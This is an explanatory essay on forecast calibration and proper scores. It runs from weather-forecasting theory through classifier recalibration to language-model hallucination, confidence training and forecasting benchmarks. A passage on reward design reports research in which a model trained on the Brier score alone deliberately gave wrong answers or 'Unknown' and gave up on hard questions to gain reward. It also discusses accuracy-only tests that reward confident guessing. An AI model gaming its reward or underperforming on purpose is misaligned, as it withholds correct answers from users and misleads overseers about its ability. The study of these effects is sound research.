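Even perfect calibration in every category shows little about what a forecaster knows. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. An informed forecaster says 100 percent on wet days and 0 percent on dry ones, while an uninformed forecaster says 50 percent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. A timid forecaster who knows the pattern but says 75 percent on wet days and 25 percent on dry ones is not.

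| Forecaster | Wet days | Dry days | Calibration term | Variance within groups | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uninformed | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Timid | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The informed and uninformed forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The timid forecaster has by far the worst calibration, with an ECE of 25 percentage points, yet is much more useful than the uninformed one. A builder whose cost-loss ratio is between 25 and 75 percent would make no mistakes with the timid forecasts, whereas with a constant forecast of 50 percent he would make the same decision every day.

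The timid forecasts are also the average of the other two sets of forecasts. DeGroot and Fienberg had warned that averaging the forecasts of two calibrated people can produce uncalibrated ones. In this example, the averaged forecasts are worse than the better forecaster's but much better than the other's.

### Why a consistent forecaster expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid considered a forecaster who each day sees what has happened and gives a probability for the next day. He proved that if the forecaster is coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the laws of probability, they must be certain that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run.

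If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30 percent expects the outcome minus his forecast to be zero on average, whatever happened before. His errors therefore add up like the winnings from fair bets, which grow much more slowly than the number of bets, so he expects his average error to shrink towards zero. Over 400 forecasts of 50 percent, he expects with 95 percent probability that rain will fall on about 45 to 55 percent of the days. The same holds for any set of days, provided that he selects each day before knowing its weather.

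Now suppose it rained after 320 of those 400 forecasts. The forecaster cannot make the natural correction, to 80 percent next time, without abandoning the probabilities he started with. He knew his record so far each time he gave a forecast, so if he thought it was relevant, he should have used it then. Under his own probabilities, the 400 outcomes were like tosses of a fair coin, where a run of heads does not change the chance of heads on the next toss.

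Dawid thought that no realistic forecaster would be so sure of himself, and the result shook his confidence in coherence as a universal standard. He recommended that people treat their probabilities as they would a statistical system, using it while it works and changing it when the evidence goes against it, even though this is incoherent. The statistician Joseph Kadane replied in a published comment that no one can meet the theorem's requirements. The forecaster would need to decide in advance how to respond to every possible observation, including meteorological theories not yet invented. Real forecasters have no such plan to abandon, so they can reasonably learn from a bad record.

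One of Dawid's examples also shows how little a forecaster needs to know to be calibrated. Suppose he has seen r rainy days out of n and always forecasts

(r + 1) / (n + 2)

If it rains every other day, his forecasts settle close to 50 percent, and so does the frequency of rain. He knows only how often it has rained, yet he passes the usual calibration test whenever the overall frequency settles. He would fail a test limited to the days after rain, because those days are always dry and his forecasts for them are still close to 50 percent.

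### Calibration without any knowledge of the weather

Counting rainy days can fail if the frequency of rain keeps changing. Suppose an opponent controls the weather, making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and keeping it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, whatever fixed rule the forecaster uses.

But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can beat the opponent by choosing his probabilities partly at random. The opponent may know the forecaster's method but not the result of the day's random draw. In the long run, the forecaster can make his probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as he likes, whatever the weather does.

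In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game over a fixed number of days. The forecaster may use only a limited set of probabilities, such as multiples of 10 percent, and loses more the worse his calibration is.

1. Suppose the opponent has to reveal the strategy first, including any random choices it involves but not their results.
2. The forecaster can then calculate the true chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed probability.
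3. Rounding moves each forecast by at most 5 percentage points, and over many days luck averages out, so he ends up close to calibrated.
4. In a finite game of this kind, the minimax theorem guarantees that a player who can choose at random does equally well without seeing the opponent's strategy first.

A suitable random strategy therefore exists, and some are very simple. Suppose it has rained on three more days than expected after a forecaster's 40 percent forecasts, and on three fewer days than expected after his 50 percent forecasts. He tosses a coin to choose between the two for his next forecast, without considering the weather conditions. If it rains, he is equally likely to increase one discrepancy or reduce the other, by nearly equal amounts, so the effects almost cancel on average. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed but again almost cancel.

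Stricter tests do not fully solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni which shows that if a test ends after a fixed number of days and almost always passes someone who knows the true probabilities, a forecaster who knows the test can pass it without knowing anything about the weather. But passing it this way may take an impractical amount of computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is probably infeasible.

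Comparing two forecasters is easier than showing that a single forecaster is reliable. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters is informed, a simple test can identify which one. Foster and Vohra likewise think proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot show that one forecaster's probabilities are correct, because nobody knows the best possible score in advance.

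The theorem gives no reason to suspect that the Philadelphia forecasters chose their probabilities at random. The weather does not react to forecasts, and rain was far more frequent after their high forecasts than after their low ones. The results matter more when someone offers good calibration as the only evidence of skill.

### Calibeating

An expert could use a random method of this kind to become calibrated, but only by ignoring everything he knows about the weather. Foster and Hart therefore asked whether someone can correct an expert's calibration without losing the expertise. This is easy in hindsight. If it rained on 40 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast, changing each of those forecasts to 40 percent removes the calibration term and leaves the groups as they were. It is harder to make the correction day by day, before the final frequencies are known.

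Their solution is to replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. They proved that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the expert's calibration term, even if the weather and the expert's habits keep changing. They call this "calibeating". For the timid forecaster on alternate days, the corrected forecasts become 100 and 0 percent after he has used each of his two forecasts once. For the uninformed forecaster, they stay near 50 percent, because the correction cannot add information that his forecasts lack.

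The gain can take a very long time to appear, though, because each frequency at first comes from only a few cases, and the resulting errors can outweigh it. If the method had started with Philadelphia's stated probabilities and the rainy occasions in each group had come in random order, it would have raised the Brier score for 12 to 24 hours ahead from 0.0899 to about 0.0965. Those forecasters had almost no miscalibration to remove. Epstein's 1966 method, which gave the stated probability the weight of ten observed cases, would have raised the score less.

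The corrected forecasts may be uncalibrated, so someone could calibeat them again. Foster and Hart give a more complicated method that uses random choices to produce forecasts that are calibrated and improve on the expert's. Another version improves on several experts at once.

### Recht's criticism of forecasting skill

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, extends this criticism to nearly all measures of forecasting. In *Calibrated Games* (2026), he argues that anyone who knows the measure in advance can do well on it by careful bookkeeping. The simplest such measure only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster can say 100 percent whenever there have been more rainy days so far than he has forecast, and 0 percent otherwise. The number of rainy days he has forecast then never differs from the actual number by more than one, although his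 individual forecasts are absurd.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys more general methods of this kind, which choose each forecast to correct for past mistakes. Such a method can satisfy several tests at once, such as calibration at each stated probability or within each season. Recht warns that "cooking the books isn't the same as clairvoyance", and includes the Brier score among the measures that such bookkeeping can satisfy.

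Recht is clearly right about calibration, but his claim about the Brier score needs more care. He acknowledges that nobody can guarantee a low Brier score against an opponent who chooses the weather after hearing the forecast. A forecaster can guarantee doing almost as well as the best constant forecast chosen in hindsight. If it rains every other day, that forecast is 50 percent, and its Brier score is 0.25. A bookkeeper's score can approach the informed forecaster's score of 0 only if he takes into account whether it rained the day before.

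Bookkeeping can therefore replace a forecaster's understanding only when it has the right information. It can still produce useful forecasts, as a MOS equation does when it corrects past errors without understanding the weather. If two forecasters have predicted the same large set of days, a clearly better Brier score is still good evidence of better use of the available information. Foster and Hart also conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

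### Better calibration, worse classifiers

These problems also occur in machine learning practice. One of the 21 classifiers in Manokhin's comparison ignored its inputs and always gave the base rate. It ranked first for calibration and last for telling positive cases from negative ones. Its first place was almost inevitable, because the calibration test mainly checks whether the average probability matches the overall frequency, and the training and test sets had nearly the same base rate. A classifier that gave every case its true probability would probably have scored worse on that test, because the outcomes would still have varied by chance.

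Recalibration helped some of the real classifiers and harmed others. A method related to isotonic regression improved the calibration of both XGBoost and CatBoost. It also improved XGBoost's logarithmic score in 85 percent of test runs. CatBoost's average result on the calibration test improved by about a third, but its logarithmic score improved in only 24 percent of runs and was about 2 percent worse on average, which the calibration test alone would not have shown.

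Resin's study gives a more extreme example from a 2022 paper by Chirag Gupta and Aaditya Ramdas, which recommended correcting each category's probabilities by histogram binning without rescaling the results to add up to 1. On CIFAR-10, the set of photographs in ten categories, this improved calibration but more than doubled the Brier score. The damage was much worse on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. All figures in the table except accuracy are multiplied by 100.

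| Correction on CIFAR-100 | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.039 | 0.702 | 0.327 | 77.5% |
| Histogram binning | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.865 | 48.3% |
| Histogram binning, rescaled | 0.036 | 0.494 | 0.532 | 48.3% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression, rescaled | 0.033 | 0.703 | 0.320 | 77.3% |

Plain histogram binning is more than ten times better than no correction on the calibration term, yet it leaves the classifiers wrong more often than right, probably because its groups are too large. Suppose each of the hundred categories is equally common, and the method sorts the probabilities for "tiger" into ten groups of equal size. The top group contains 10 percent of the photographs, but only 1 percent of all photographs show tigers. Even if every tiger is in that group, the observed frequency is only 10 percent. A photograph that the network was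 99 percent sure showed a tiger now gets a probability of 10 percent for "tiger", and it may get the same probability for several other animals.

The probabilities for one photograph also no longer add up to 100 percent, and Resin asks how anyone could interpret them or use them in a decision. Rescaling them restores the sum and some of the resolution, but not the accuracy. Smoothed isotonic regression avoids the problem because it gives different corrected values to cases the network rated differently. It again had the best Brier score, although it improved the calibration term only slightly.

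### When calibration error is worth reporting

Calibration error is most useful when reported with a proper score for the same cases. The proper score shows which classifier gives better probabilities overall, and the calibration term shows how much of the remaining error a simple correction might remove. A large calibration term, as for the raw ensemble at Niamey, suggests trying a correction first. If the term is tiny, as in Philadelphia, only better information will help much.

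Calibration also matters to people who take probabilities at face value. A bank that refuses a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud is above 4 percent needs probabilities near 4 percent to be accurate. An average over all payments can hide an error in that range, because most payments have a much lower probability of fraud. The bank should therefore check calibration near the thresholds it uses.

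A classifier's calibration can also change once it is in use, just as the MOS rain probabilities became too low when the Weather Bureau changed its model in 1969. If a hospital's program keeps predicting an average risk of 10 percent while 15 percent of patients fall ill, the gap is an early sign that the patients or the records have changed. Accuracy might barely change, because most of the patients who fall ill could still have predicted risks well below 50 percent.

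## Language models scored right or wrong

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are neural networks that predict the next word of a text. Developers compare these models mostly by accuracy, on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests help explain why models still hallucinate, meaning that they state falsehoods with confidence.

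### What the probability refers to

People who call a language model "calibrated" can mean different things, because it can produce several kinds of probability.

| Probability of | Where it comes from | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The next word | The network's raw output | Compare it with the words that follow in real text |
| An answer being true | The probability of the word "true" when someone asks the model whether its answer is true or false | Count how often answers with a similar probability are right |
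| An answer being right, as stated in words | A number the model writes, such as "80 percent confident" | Count how often answers with that stated confidence are right |

A language model can be well calibrated about the next word but poorly calibrated about whether an answer is right. If 30 percent of the sentences that name a country's capital give the same wrong city, a well-calibrated next-word predictor gives that city a probability of 30 percent, although the chance that it is the capital is zero. A right answer can also be written in several ways, such as "1.5" and "3/2", and the model splits the answer's probability among them.

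Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, studied a model that reasons at length before it answers. They averaged the probabilities of the words in its final answers and found the averages far too high. The model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so in the last step it did little more than copy that answer.

In a multiple-choice test, the next word is the letter of the answer, so the first two kinds of probability are nearly the same. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It was much less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model tries out answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

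### The argument that guessing pays

The argument of Kalai and colleagues has four premises.

1. Some questions have answers that the model does not know.
2. The most influential tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know".
3. Under that scoring, any answer with some chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know".
4. Developers train and select models to do well on these tests.

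If all four are true, developers will tend to end up with models that guess.

The first premise is clear enough without proof, but Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem about how often a pretrained model should err. Suppose 20 percent of the birthdays in the model's training text appear there only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20 percent of the birthdays in further text would then be new to the model. A model that imitates the text faithfully will also produce birthdays for the people whose birthdays it hasn't seen, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong. It should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

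This extends the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), where "calibrated" refers to the prediction of text. A model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure predicts text badly, but its stated confidence can still be perfectly calibrated.

For the second premise, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies out of 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a false answer may score higher than an honest refusal to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four other popular tests also give no credit for abstaining.

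The third premise is arithmetic. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and "I don't know" has none. The fourth premise, about how companies behave, is harder to establish from outside. But companies do publish scores on these tests when they release models, and reinforcement learning often uses the same right-or-wrong scoring as its reward.

### What a penalty changes

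Suppose a wrong answer loses L points instead of earning 0. A model whose answer has a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p)L

from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should answer only when

p > L / (1 + L)

This is Elkan's threshold again, with L as the loss from giving a wrong answer and 1 as the loss from withholding a right one. The table gives the expected score for answering.

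| Chance of being right | No penalty (threshold 0%) | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The scores below are per 100 questions.

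| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |

On accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead of the other model, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would put the other model ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, both models score lower than a program that declines every question.

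Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state the penalty in each question, which they call an "open rubric". If the penalty is hidden, a model has to guess how cautious to be, much as a forecaster who says only "rain" or "no rain" has to guess his users' costs. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of their paper published in *Nature*, tests open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It also tests a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

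Without a stated rule, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 at a penalty of 1. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. The improvement at a penalty of zero is less impressive because the model picked the better of its two answers there instead of abstaining.

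When told the rule, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too rarely. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question.

Penalties also have the same main drawback as yes-or-no forecasts, because the answers depend on a single threshold and people who use chatbots rarely state one. If the model gave a probability, they could apply their own threshold. Kalai and colleagues reply that numbers can sound unnatural, such as "1/365 certain" of a birthday, and that it is often better to withhold an answer that is almost certainly wrong than to give it with a probability attached.

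### Other explanations of false answers

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that the cause lies in how language models work. On this view, a model cannot detect when it lacks a basis for an answer, so a test that rewards abstention can only teach it to produce "I don't know" in contexts that resemble its training examples.

Results in the *Nature* paper count against the strong form of this objection. In a separate run on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini answered 37 percent of the questions and got 43 percent of those answers right. When instructed always to make its best guess, it answered nearly all of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose only from 16.0 to 21.8 percent. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so the model had mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong, whatever the mechanism.

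Incentives do not explain every false answer. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", probably because language models process text in chunks of several letters. A related model that spells words out as it reasons counts correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, and no penalty for guessing would correct a falsehood to which the model assigns a high probability.

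*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) lists several rival mechanisms for hallucination, including unchecked claims that accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to correct itself, so the net effect is unclear. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. Training copies of the same model with different rewards is a good way to isolate the effect of incentives.

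### Training on a proper score

Damani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They had it give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With x equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

x − (q − x)²

or the usual point for a right answer minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the best confidence to state is the true chance p of being right. The expected reward is then

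p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The first term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), which is equally high for answers that are certainly wrong and certainly right. A model could get perfect scores by answering nonsense with a confidence of 0 percent. The logarithmic score can have the same problem even with the first term included. For an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, the expected reward using natural logarithms is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for nonsense given with 0 percent confidence.

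The researchers trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the evidence needed to answer. The last two columns are averages over six sets of questions that the model had not trained on.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
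|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Brier-based reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong 37 percent of the time, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be if it gave every answer 100 percent confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA still fell during training, but only because it got more answers right. On the other questions, where its accuracy barely changed, its calibration got worse. This is fairly direct evidence that right-or-wrong rewards encourage overconfidence.

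The Brier-based reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. But always stating 62.1 percent, the model's overall accuracy, would have given a Brier score of 0.235, so the skill score is only about 11 percent. The model's stated confidence matched its overall accuracy much better than it distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar questions, its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

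In a second experiment, on mathematics, the Brier-based reward lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 72.7 percent. A separate model trained to judge the answers matched it on calibration error and had a slightly better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.17. The new reward's main advantage there is that it needs one model instead of two.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that training can lead a model to give wrong answers deliberately. When they trained a smaller Qwen model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on every set of questions, including easy mathematics problems that it otherwise got right 95 percent of the time. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

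Doubling the usual weight of the Brier score makes the expected reward p(2p − 1), which is negative when p, the chance of a correct answer, is below 50 percent. The model therefore earns more reward by giving up on hard questions. On the altered HotpotQA questions, its accuracy was 53 percent on the easy ones and 10 percent on the hard ones, compared with 63 and 21 percent after right-or-wrong training. With the usual weight, accuracy stayed about the same as after right-or-wrong training.

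Tan and colleagues also proved that rewards of this kind are equivalent to averages of Kalai's penalties over many thresholds. For the Brier-based reward, we can rescale the test with threshold t so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q. Over all thresholds, a right answer earns a total of q − q²/2 and a wrong one loses q²/2. Doubling these gives the reward that Damani and colleagues used, which is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Murphy's 1966 result has the same form, with users' cost-loss ratios in place of the thresholds.

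Other researchers have since extended the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to give several possible answers with a probability for each.

### How calibrated the strongest models are

Recent tests of stated confidence show large differences between models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a September 2026 study of question answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had an average stated confidence of 98.5 percent on 123 answers, but 83 percent of them were right. It made 21 errors, while its stated confidence implied about 2. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same kind of question and mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find.

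*ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) reports the Brier score alongside accuracy and calibration error. The last column shows the Brier score each model would get if it always stated its own accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score for a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
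| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the Brier score because Gemini got more questions right, but Claude's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. Flash-Lite would have done much better by stating 55 percent every time. A human tester had the lowest calibration error.

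Calibration also depends on the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 when they filled gaps in proofs. At the highest confidence level, where users are most likely to rely on an answer, GPT-5.2's error was below 0.01 and Gemini's was 0.12.

Some models can rank unsolved problems by how likely the models are to solve them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the model had given the success the higher probability about 71 percent of the time, compared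 with 50 percent for random ranking. Like any measure based on the ROC curve, this does not show whether the probabilities themselves were right.

### Forecasting real events

Language models that predict future events face a test much like a weather forecaster's. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses the Brier score to score the probabilities that models give for such events. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. A program generates the others from data series such as share prices.

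The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute later put the gap at 0.017 and projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026.

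They seem to have done so sooner. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several systems' accuracy from the superforecasters'. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with automated news searches. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the observed one about 41 percent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 percent, which is weaker support for parity. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

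Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast* it points out that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the humans and the models answered different questions and the institute has to adjust statistically for their difficulty. The firm has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), Good Judgment also reports that earlier signs of parity did not last. Four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had been settled.

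Another weakness of market questions is that forecasters see the current market price and can copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the prices they had received. As of August, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of entrants tested. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Meteorologists would use the price as the reference forecast when calculating skill, so a forecaster who copied it would score zero.

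People have beaten automated forecasters in direct contests, though the detailed results are older. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat a team of the best automated forecasters in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would allow a comparison on the same questions.
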